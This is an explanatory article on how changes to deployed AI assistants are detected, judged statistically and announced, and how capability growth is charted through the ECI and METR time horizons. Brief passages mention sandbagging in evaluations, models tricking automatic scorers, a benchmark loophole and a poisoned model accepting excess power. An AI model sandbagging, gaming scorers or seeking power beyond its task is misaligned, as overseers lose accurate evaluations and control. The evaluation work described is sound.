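# Detecting, judging and announcing material changes in what a deployed AI assistant can do

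## What changes in an AI assistant after it is released?

An AI assistant is a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and answers questions, writes text and code, or carries out tasks in other software. Widely used examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Most people use an assistant through a website or phone app, but the program runs on computers that the company controls. The company can therefore change it at any time, and users don't have to install anything and may not notice. Such changes are frequent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* have entries under fourteen dates in October 2026, covering changes as different as a new model and a way to pay for subscriptions in Vietnam.

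Some of these changes affect what the assistant can do, some affect only its manner, and many make no difference to most people. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the assistant's parts.

### The model and the harness

Every assistant is built around a model, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or an image, into an output, usually text. The output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on large amounts of data. A model cannot open a file or look at a website by itself. It needs a harness, the software that gives it instructions and context and runs its tools. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as the part that determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where information is kept between steps and when the work may stop. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical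 Research* (2026) quotes V. Trivedy of the software company LangChain, who counts everything other than the model as the harness.

The assistant is the whole product, made up of a model, its harness, the filters that block harmful material and the on-screen interface. Policy documents such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) call this kind of combination an "AI system".

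Because the parts are separate, an assistant can gain an ability without a new model or any change to the existing model's weights. On 27 October 2026 OpenAI let people connect their iCloud calendars to ChatGPT, which could then look up and change appointments that users previously had to copy into the chat by hand. This works through the ordinary loop of tool use that *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes. When a user asks whether Thursday afternoon is free, the model, whose instructions list a calendar tool, produces a short piece of structured text requesting Thursday's events. The harness recognises the request, queries the calendar and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its answer.

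The new part can come from someone other than the assistant's developer. In November 2026, Google made a calendar connector generally available. It lets AI agents, including those of other companies, search Google calendars, respond to invitations and suggest meeting times.

### Three layers of change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what providers disclose, sorts changes after release into three layers: model, system and surface.

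A change at the model layer alters the weights. Developers may train the model further, or compress it to make it cheaper to run, either by storing the weights with less numerical precision (quantization) or by training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 3 October 2025 give an everyday example of further training. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to recognise signs of emotional distress more accurately and respond to them better. Someone who wrote to ChatGPT about a personal crisis in September and again in late October could get noticeably different replies, even though the product's name had not changed.

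The system layer covers most of what surrounds the model, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the harness places before a conversation), the tools, the memory, the filters, the routing that sends a request to one model or another, and the amount of computation the model may use for "thinking" before it answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update unintentionally shortened the Extended setting too, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. For 25 days, people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it than before, although the model and the setting's label had not changed.

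Differences at the surface layer depend on where a person uses the assistant. Besides its app, a company usually offers a developer interface, or API, through which other firms' software sends requests to the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps begin every conversation with a system prompt that the company occasionally updates, and those updates do not apply to the API. A shop owner who tries out questions in the Claude app may therefore get different answers from a customer service tool built on the API. Abraham and Bucknall also count switching models in the middle of a session as a surface change. From March 2026, for example, ChatGPT openly switched paying users to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini when they reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

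### Capability, behaviour and elicitation

An assistant's capability is what it can do when someone prompts and equips it well, while its behaviour is what it does under given conditions. In January 2026 OpenAI revised the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. A user who had relied on it for stiff business letters might then have got chatty ones. If asking for a formal tone restored the old style, the behaviour had changed but the capability had not. The calendar connection, by contrast, added to the assistant's capability.

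The gap between what a model can do and what it does by default can be wide. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) examined solutions that do not rely on cause and effect, which models have learned but tend not to produce under standard prompting. Three models produced such solutions in 80 to 87 percent of trials when explicitly asked for them. This was an exploratory check added after the main study, with only 30 trials per model, so it shows that the models have the ability but gives little evidence of how strong it is.

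Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a capability, and it can affect results more than the change they want to measure. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation on certain multi-step tasks affected results much more than changing the model version. A developer who improves the test prompts between two releases may therefore record progress that comes from the prompts rather than the model. One remedy is to keep the elicitation constant. Another is to study its effect directly. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes holding the model fixed and varying only the software around it, across four conditions that start from plain question and answer.

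Passing a sound test demonstrates a capability, but failing one may mean only that this attempt did not bring the capability out. For this reason, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), whose experiments used a single simple harness, treats its scores as a lower bound. A model may also perform below its capabilities in an evaluation, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "sandbagging".

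### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

Comparing an assistant before and after a change requires a baseline, the earlier version it is compared against, and a way to call that version by name. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, snapshots let developers "lock in a specific version of the model". An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model that ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records new versions behind it in June, August and October 2026. Abraham and Bucknall found that deepseek-chat, an alias of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

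It is hard to tell from the form of a model name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for a snapshot whose full name ends in a date, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same form, is itself a snapshot.

An assistant's behaviour can change even when the model behind it is a true snapshot. Anthropic promises that the weights behind an identifier will not change, but the request router, the safety filters and the software that selects each word of the output can, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. Faults in the surrounding software can have larger effects. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to developers, OpenAI fixed a fault in how images reached the two models, which had degraded their understanding of pictures. The models' names did not change, and OpenAI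 advised developers who used images to run their evaluations again.

Drift is any change over time in the behaviour of what appears to be the same assistant. One possible cause is a silent update, a change that affects users and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and date. The provider need not be hiding the change. The cut to Extended thinking in January must have begun as a silent update, because the company did not know it had made the change and so could not announce it. The image fix in September was not silent, because OpenAI published the date and the models concerned.

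### Benchmarks and regression tests

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI models or assistants. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real problem reports from popular Python programming projects. A solution passes only if it repairs the fault without breaking anything that worked before. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reported that scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 40 percent to more than 80 percent in one year.

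A benchmark of this kind measures the limits of what an assistant can do. It is less suited to finding regressions, which are things the assistant did acceptably before an update and does worse after it. To find those, developers keep a regression test set of tasks the assistant already handles and run it again after every change. Anthropic advises that capability tests should start with a low pass rate, to leave room for improvement, and that regression tests should pass nearly every time, so that any drop indicates a fault. As the assistant masters the capability tasks, they move into the regression set. A team can begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures.

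Small tests also make it easier to find out why a score changed, according to Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. They write that teams relying on large benchmarks often see a combined score move by a few points without knowing why, and they recommend adding tests of single actions. One of their tests asks about the weather in Mountain View, California, and checks whether the assistant searched the web or answered from memory. If that test starts to fail after an edit to the instructions, the team knows which behavior to investigate.

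### Detecting, judging and telling

When an assistant changes, someone has to detect the change, judge whether it matters, and tell the people it affects. Each task can go wrong by missing a real change or raising a false alarm.

False alarms arise because an assistant's output varies from one attempt to the next even when the assistant hasn't changed. In an example from Anthropic, an assistant that completes a task 75 percent of the time has a 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 percent, chance of succeeding in all three of three attempts. A tester who took any failure in three attempts as a sign of damage would raise a false alarm about this assistant more often than not. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false alarms, but for a given number of attempts it also lets more real regressions go undetected.

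Whether a change matters depends on how the assistant is used. The image fault of September 2026 did not matter to a firm that sent the models only text, but it could have been serious for one that used them to read scanned invoices. A change is material for a given use when it is large enough that someone should test the assistant again, be told, or act differently. Laws have their own terms, such as the EU AI Act's "substantial modification". People can miss a material change, but they can also see one where there is none because they trust a score too much. For example, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in one benchmark because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic says the model's solution was better for the customer than the one the test expected.

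Users learn from experience when to trust an AI assistant, and after an update that experience may mislead them. In *Update Opacity*, whose title refers to users' inability to understand why the same input now gives a different output, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue against announcing either nothing or everything. Announcing nothing undermines the grounds on which people rely on the system, while announcing everything buries the important notices among trivial ones. They also do not think developers can avoid choosing what to announce by halting updates, because an unchanged system gradually becomes less suited to the conditions around it. Developers therefore have to decide which changes to report, when, and to whom. Even when a change is reported, users may not be able to read the notice in time. In their example, a doctor treating an emergency may have access to an update's documentation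 but no realistic chance to read it.

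## How can a real change be told from chance variation?

Suppose an assistant passes 80 percent of 500 test tasks before an update and 77 percent of the same tasks afterwards. The update may have made it worse, but an unchanged assistant's score can also differ by that much from one day to the next. To tell which explanation is right, a tester has to know how much the score varies without an update.

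### Why an unchanged assistant gets different scores

One source of variation is that a model normally chooses each word partly at random. Testers can switch this off by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, but tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic can still change which word it chooses. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same command twice on an unchanged Llama model, and 1.3 percent of the outcomes switched between right and wrong. When they moved the model to different hardware or serving software, which in theory should make no difference, up to 2.8 percent switched.

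The choice of questions adds more variation. A test contains only a few of the questions people might ask, and an equally good set would contain some that are easier or harder for the assistant. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a model that can answer half of all possible true-or-false questions. On a random set of 100, its score will typically be about five questions above or below 50, even if it always gives the same answer to the same question.

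When an assistant uses live tools, its test results also depend on what those tools return. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) describes an assistant that has to look up a supplier's current return policy. If the supplier rewrites the policy page between two test runs, the assistant's answer may change even though the assistant hasn't. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026) warns that the same evaluation of the same system can give different scores on different days. Testers can reduce this problem by running the old and new versions at the same time, or by giving both the same recorded tool results.

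Finally, the grader may change. Testers cannot check an essay or a reply to an upset customer against an answer key, so they often have another AI model grade it. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that a Gemini model graded the same 150 answers on two successive days. It labelled 75 of them "endorse" on the first day, but withdrew that label from 24 of the 75 on the second. The likely cause was that the program the researchers used to access Gemini had updated itself overnight and was now adding about 520 tokens (short pieces of text) before their prompt. The researchers then kept the program at one version and turned off its automatic updates.

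A deliberate upgrade of the grader can do more damage. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the grader of a fixed set of proposals, 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent changed. The new grader also gave 93 percent of all proposals the same score, which would make it hard to notice if the proposals themselves got better or worse. Even new instructions to the same model can distort the grading. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitated a silent change of grading policy by instructing the same grading model to choose the lower score whenever it was undecided between two.

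The remedy is to keep the old version's answers and have one version of the grader mark the old and new answers together. If the old answers get different marks from last time, the grader has changed. The grader doesn't have to be perfect. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a grader's biases cancel out when they are the same before and after a change, unless the grader can't detect the change at all.

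Kaplan also measured the combined effect of chance directly, by comparing two runs of each of 40 model set-ups on the same 180 questions. The two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Most of the variation came from the models rather than the grader, so more questions would have improved precision more than a better grader.

### Standard errors and the test for two versions

The standard error states how far a score typically strays from the assistant's true success rate by chance. For a test of n unrelated items and a success rate p, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

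SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If an assistant answers 80 percent of 500 items correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true rate in about 95 percent of such tests. Here the range is 76.5 to 83.5 percent.

If the two versions took separate tests, with different items, their errors combine:

SE of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

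In the example, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the 3-point fall is only about 1.2 standard errors. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. Statisticians call this probability the p-value. By convention, they treat a difference as significant when the p-value is below 5 percent, which here would require a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors.

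These formulas assume that test items are unrelated, which is often false. Several questions may concern the same passage of text, and an assistant that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. On one reading test, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once the calculation allowed for this. A tester would need nine times as many questions to make up for that. Rewording a question six times, as Kaplan did, doesn't produce six independent questions either, so Kaplan counted each group of six as one in the calculations.

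How large a test would detect a fall from 80 to 77 percent, roughly the size of a drop that Anthropic found in its programming assistant, Claude Code? The usual aims are a false alarm in no more than 5 percent of tests when nothing has changed, and an 80 percent chance of noticing the fall when it is real, which is called 80 percent power. To meet both, the true fall must equal 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance, and the other 0.84 allow for samples that happen to make the fall look smaller than it is. If δ is the size of the fall, the number of items for each version is

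n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / δ²

n = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The 500-item test was therefore far too small. Because δ is squared, detecting a drop half as large requires four times as many items.

### Comparing answers to the same items

A much smaller test is enough if both versions answer the same items. An item that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out, leaving the items on which the versions disagree.

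The standard method for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, published in 1947. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains it with 20 tasks attempted by two methods. Both methods succeed on 7 tasks and both fail on 4, so these 11 tasks don't show which method is better. On the other 9, the new method fixes 8 failures and breaks 1 success. If the methods were equally good, each of the 9 would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, would then have a probability of about 4 percent, so the difference is just significant.

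The same reasoning applies to the fall from 80 to 77 percent. Suppose that 870 items go to both versions and that 10 percent of the outcomes differ. The results would then look like this:

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 639 | 57 |
| **Wrong before** | 30 | 144 |

For larger tests, McNemar's statistic replaces the coin-toss calculation. If b items went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is

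(b − c)² / (b + c) = (57 − 30)² / (57 + 30) ≈ 8.4

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level, so this test would detect the fall. A tester who ignored the pairing and treated the two percentages as results from separate tests would get a difference of only 1.6 standard errors and miss the fall.

The figure of 870 comes from a formula like the earlier one. Kübler and colleagues show that if two versions are equally accurate, the variance of the measured difference is simply f / n, where f is the share of outcomes that differ. This gives a good approximation for small changes in accuracy:

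n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / δ² = 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870

The tester therefore has to estimate f in advance, for instance from an earlier update. If 20 percent of the outcomes differed instead of 10, detecting the same fall would take about 1,740 items.

Pairing reduces the number of items a test needs, though the saving varies. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, the typical paired test needed a little less than half as many items as an unpaired one. Kotawala also warns against the common shortcut of taking a sample size from a calculator made for separate samples and adjusting it for pairing afterwards. With three of the five formulas and tools examined, this gives about half the required number. In one example, it gave 515 items when the correct number was 1,028.

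Asking each question several times and averaging the results also helps, because it removes some of the randomness in the answers. Wang estimates that on a programming test with 164 questions, two models would have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this randomness, because doing so changes how the model behaves and can make the scores vary more from question to question.

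### Flips and negative flips

An item flips when one version gets it right and the other gets it wrong. The flip rate, f in the formula above, is the share of all items that flip. A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026) give an example in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

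Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study of programs that classify images, divides the number of negative flips by the total number of items. Sheng and Lu divide it by the number of items that the old version got right. The 57 negative flips in the table give a rate of 6.6 percent by the first method and 8.2 percent by the second, so readers need to know which method was used to interpret a reported rate.

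The change in average score depends only on the difference between negative and positive flips, so large numbers of both can cancel out. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were right 78.3 percent of the time, yet they differed on 10.4 percent of the images. If a photo service had replaced one with the other, its average accuracy would have stayed the same, but it would have newly misclassified about one photo in twenty.

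Something similar happens when developers compress language models. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of storing a model's weights with less precision in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6 percent of the outcomes flipped. They found that models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often than correct ones. In one case, compression changed 5 percent of a model's correct answers and 13 percent of its incorrect ones. Some of the changed wrong answers became correct, which kept the average steady.

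Dutta and colleagues therefore propose the flip rate as a measure of how far a compressed model has moved from the original. Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur when nothing has changed, and that they don't show whether a model has become worse. They found two compressed versions of one model with almost the same flip rate, 8.7 and 9.0 percent. The first had lost no measurable accuracy, while the second had lost 0.8 points, a clearly significant fall. Accuracy falls only when more answers flip from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A company that has built its procedures around an assistant's existing answers may care about flips even when average accuracy stays the same.

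One pass and one fail on the same task are weak evidence that two versions of an assistant differ in their ability to do it. If an assistant completes a task 75 percent of the time, two runs of the same version will disagree 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5 percent, of the time. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) therefore repeats each task several times with both versions and uses a measure from clinical psychology, the Reliable Change Index, which compares the change in a task's success rate with its measurement error. A drop from nine successes in ten attempts to two almost certainly means that the task has become harder for the assistant, but a drop from nine to seven may be chance.

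Flips in one part of an assistant may also have no effect on whether the final answer is correct. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced only the search component of a question-answering system. For 143 of 6,484 questions, the new component failed to find a relevant passage that the old one had found. A correct answer became wrong in only 24 of those cases, mostly because the system had already been answering the others incorrectly.

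### False alarms from many tests

An update can damage one ability without affecting the others, which is a good reason to measure abilities separately. In Kaplan's preliminary experiment, harmful training shifted a model's behaviour in some areas, but the overall score for all seven areas did not change. However, separate tests produce more false alarms. If a tester checks 20 unrelated abilities at the 5 percent level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

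One remedy, Holm's correction, requires stronger evidence from each test, so that the chance of even one false alarm stays at or below 5 percent. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) compared several models on 546 patients' descriptions of their symptoms. One of four comparisons had a p-value of 0.035, which would normally count as significant, but Holm's correction raised it to 0.104, which is not significant.

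Such a strict rule can make the tester miss real regressions when there are many abilities to test. False discovery control accepts some false alarms but limits their share among the flagged changes. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k / m, where m is the number of tests. The tester then flags the ability with the last p-value at or below its limit, along with all those before it.

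Suppose 20 tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05. The first five limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the procedure flags three abilities. Without a correction the tester would flag five, and with Holm's correction only one. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5 percent of the changes the procedure flags will be false alarms. The procedure suits a team that will look into every flagged ability anyway. Holm's correction makes more sense when an alarm leads directly to a disruptive step, such as withdrawing the update.

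A team that only wants to know whether the assistant has become worse overall can instead pool the flips from all its tests. Kübler and colleagues pooled six benchmarks containing about 25,000 items and detected a fall of 0.8 points in a compressed model, even though its score on one benchmark had risen slightly. Pooling works best when damage is widespread. For damage to a single ability, Kübler and colleagues recommend a test based on the largest drop, corrected for the fact that it was chosen for being the largest.

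### False alarms from daily checks

Repeated checking also raises the chance of a false alarm. A team that runs an independent test at the 5 percent level every day for 30 days has a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm, even if the assistant never changes. Pooling the results each day and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant doesn't solve this, because an ordinary significance test is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance.

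Sequential tests let a team check its results as often as it likes. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The team starts with a score of 1. Each time an item flips, it multiplies the score by 1.3 if the flip is negative and by 0.7 if it is positive. If the versions are equally good, both kinds of flip are equally likely, so the score has no tendency to grow on average. In that case, Ville's inequality guarantees that the score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however long the team keeps watching, so the team can set its alarm at 20. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends this inequality as a basis for continuous monitoring. The 57 negative and 30 positive flips in the earlier example would bring the score to about 70, well above the alarm level.

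The same mathematics provides a confidence sequence, a range for the size of the change that the team can update after every result. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that an ordinary 95 percent interval is guaranteed only at one planned sample size, while a confidence sequence has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value throughout the test.

In Kotawala's leaderboard comparisons, sequential testing roughly doubled the threshold that a difference had to pass. The betting score also shrinks during long periods without change, so it reacts slowly if a fault appears months later. A team can start a new score after each known update if it divides the permitted 5 percent among the successive scores. It should also rerun the old version each time, if that version is still available. Otherwise, an answer that the old version once got right by luck may count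 as a new negative flip every day.

### Showing that nothing important has changed

After an update, developers often want to say that the assistant is as good as before. Finding "no significant difference" doesn't show that, because a small test can miss a large change. In the example with 500 separate items for each version, the 3-point fall was not significant, but the 95 percent range for the true change ran from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 2. A test with five items for each version would almost never show a significant difference between any two versions.

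An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by presuming a material change until the data show otherwise. The tester states a margin, the largest change that would not matter, and then calculates a 90 percent range for the true change. If the whole range lies within the margin on both sides of zero, the test supports equivalence at the 5 percent level. The range is 90 percent rather than 95 because the method uses two tests, one for each side, each with a 5 percent error rate. A non-inferiority test uses only the lower side, which suits a developer who wants to rule out a serious fall and would welcome an improvement.

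Suppose two versions get the same score on 870 shared items, but their outcomes differ on 10 percent of them. The standard error is √(0.10 / 870), or 1.1 points, and the 90 percent range extends 1.8 points either way. The developer can claim equivalence within 2 points but not within 1. If the versions are equally good and their outcomes differ on 10 percent of items, the developer needs about 690 items for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 3-point fall, and about 6,200 for the same chance of ruling out a 1-point fall.

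The two kinds of test can seem to conflict. In one large comparison, Kübler and colleagues found that a compressed model lost 0.29 points, with a standard error of 0.14. The loss was significant in their pooled test, though not in every test they applied. The 90 percent range for the loss runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the model was also equivalent to the original within a 1-point margin. A significance test can't show whether a loss of this size matters for a given use.

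A test can also show neither a difference nor equivalence. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that grade essays. The researchers predicted beforehand that the graders' reliability, measured by how well their scores agreed with reference scores, would stay equivalent within a set margin. None of the five was shown to be equivalent. In four cases reliability had measurably changed, upwards for some graders and downwards for others. The fifth result, for a Llama model, was inconclusive because the data could not rule out either a change that mattered or no change at all, and the right response is a larger test.

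Even a successful equivalence test covers only the conditions tested. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful, and asked whether it would accept more resources or power than its task needed. When the model reasoned before answering, it gave the desired answer only 1.2 points less often than a version trained on correct advice. The range of uncertainty lay well inside Kaplan's 5-point reference margin. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the desired answer 30 points less often.

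## How can the growth of an assistant's abilities be charted over years?

Giving two versions of an assistant the same test items works well when the versions are a few months apart, but not over several years, because models improve until nearly all of them pass. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a guide from a research group that tracks AI progress, models' scores on a benchmark tend to get close to the maximum within one to three years. After that, even a much better model can hardly score higher.

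Tests can also leak. Once questions and answers are public, they may end up in the text that developers use to train later models, which can then recall an answer instead of working it out. The evaluation organisation METR keeps some of its tasks private for this reason. When it tests an open model, it looks for a computing provider that won't retain the data.

When scores on a test approach the maximum or its questions leak, testers switch to a harder one and scores fall. A result of 88 percent on the new test may then represent far more ability than 88 percent on the old one. A test with a very wide range of difficulty would last longer but be less precise. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty measure well within a narrow range of ability, but spreading them over a wide range leaves only a few at each level. Charting several years of progress therefore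 usually means linking results from several tests.

### Linking an old test to a new one

School examiners have a similar problem when students sit different papers. Their solution is item response theory, which places test-takers and test items on one scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that a test-taker gets an item right depends only on ability (θ) minus difficulty (b):

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

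If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent when ability is one point higher than difficulty, 88 percent at two points and 95 percent at three. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* lists "test-free measurement" among the model's attractions, meaning that an estimate of ability doesn't depend on which items the tester used, provided the model fits the data.

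To link two tests, the tester keeps some old items in the new one. Suppose all the items on an old test have difficulty 0, an arbitrary starting point. The 2024 version of an assistant gets 73 percent of them right, so its ability is 1. In 2025 the tester adds a set of harder items. The 2025 version gets 88 percent of the old items right, so its ability is 2. It gets half of the new items right, so their difficulty is also 2. In 2026 the tester drops the old items. The 2026 version gets 88 percent of the new items right, so its ability is two points above their difficulty, or 4.

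| Version | Old items (difficulty 0) | New items (difficulty 2) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 73% | (27%) | 1 |
| 2025 | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| 2026 | (98%) | 88% | 4 |

The figures in brackets are predictions for tests that the version didn't take. The 2024 and 2026 versions weren't tested on any of the same items, but the tester can now say that the 2026 version is three points more able. The table also shows why the old test had to be replaced. If a later version reached an ability of 5, its score would rise by only one percentage point on the old items, compared with seven on the new ones.

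The link is only as reliable as the shared items. Suppose the old items had leaked before 2025 and that year's version got 95 percent of them right instead of 88. The tester would estimate its ability at 3. Because it still got half of the new items right, the tester would also set their difficulty at 3. The 2026 version would then appear to have an ability of 5. Every later estimate based on the new items would be a point too high, and the tester could not detect the mistake from those later results.

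### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Tests can be linked through shared items or shared test-takers. Few AI benchmarks share items, but many models have been tested on several benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) uses this overlap to put models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI turned the approach into a regularly updated score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

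The index treats a whole benchmark as if it were one item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a large table of results. It leaves out release dates, developers and the computing power used in training, so any steady growth over time comes from the scores and not from an assumption. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, because a benchmark that a model almost aces or almost fails provides little information about its ability.

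The units are arbitrary, like the zero point in the earlier example. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets an average estimate and a 90 percent interval for its position relative to those two. The two reference models have no interval because their scores are set by definition, not because Epoch AI knows their abilities perfectly.

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a 5-point gain represents a little over four months of progress (5 / 14 × 12). Its effect on test results depends on the benchmark. For a model going from 145 to 150, the expected score rises from 49 to 59 percent on WeirdML, a set of unusual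 machine-learning problems, and from 48 to 72 percent on the puzzles of ARC-AGI. On a benchmark that is already easy for the model, the same gain would barely change the score.

Scores from different editions of the index should not go on the same chart. Epoch AI updates its data periodically, and new results can change the scores of models already on the scale. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier analysis by Lee, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 rather than 169. Subtracting the older 166 from the newer 174 would give a lead of 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress instead of four.

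Scores from different companies' versions of the index don't match either. According to *Epoch AI*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic model card, Anthropic adapted the method for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Too few results link the public and internal data to compare the two sets of scores directly.

### METR's time horizons

A score of 174 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. METR uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has an even chance of completing. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

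For the measurements it published up to May 2026, METR used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then made six attempts at every task. Staff looked for runs in which the model had tricked the automatic scorer, and checked that it had been allowed to produce enough text. Finally, METR fitted a curve to each model's results:

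chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for other success rates, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If a model's 50 percent horizon is 12 hours, its 80 percent horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 and 45 minutes when β is 0.5. The 80 percent horizon is therefore the more useful figure for anyone who needs reliable work.

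A 50% chance of success is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Since 2019, time horizons have doubled about every 196 days. That estimate hardly changed when METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Growth has been faster since 2023, with a doubling time of 165 days on the older set.

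Individual values are much less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes having predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, an increase that should have taken about eight months at the long-run pace. However, the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which could mean anything from almost no progress to about two years' worth. The interval was so wide because the set contained few tasks that the model couldn't already do.

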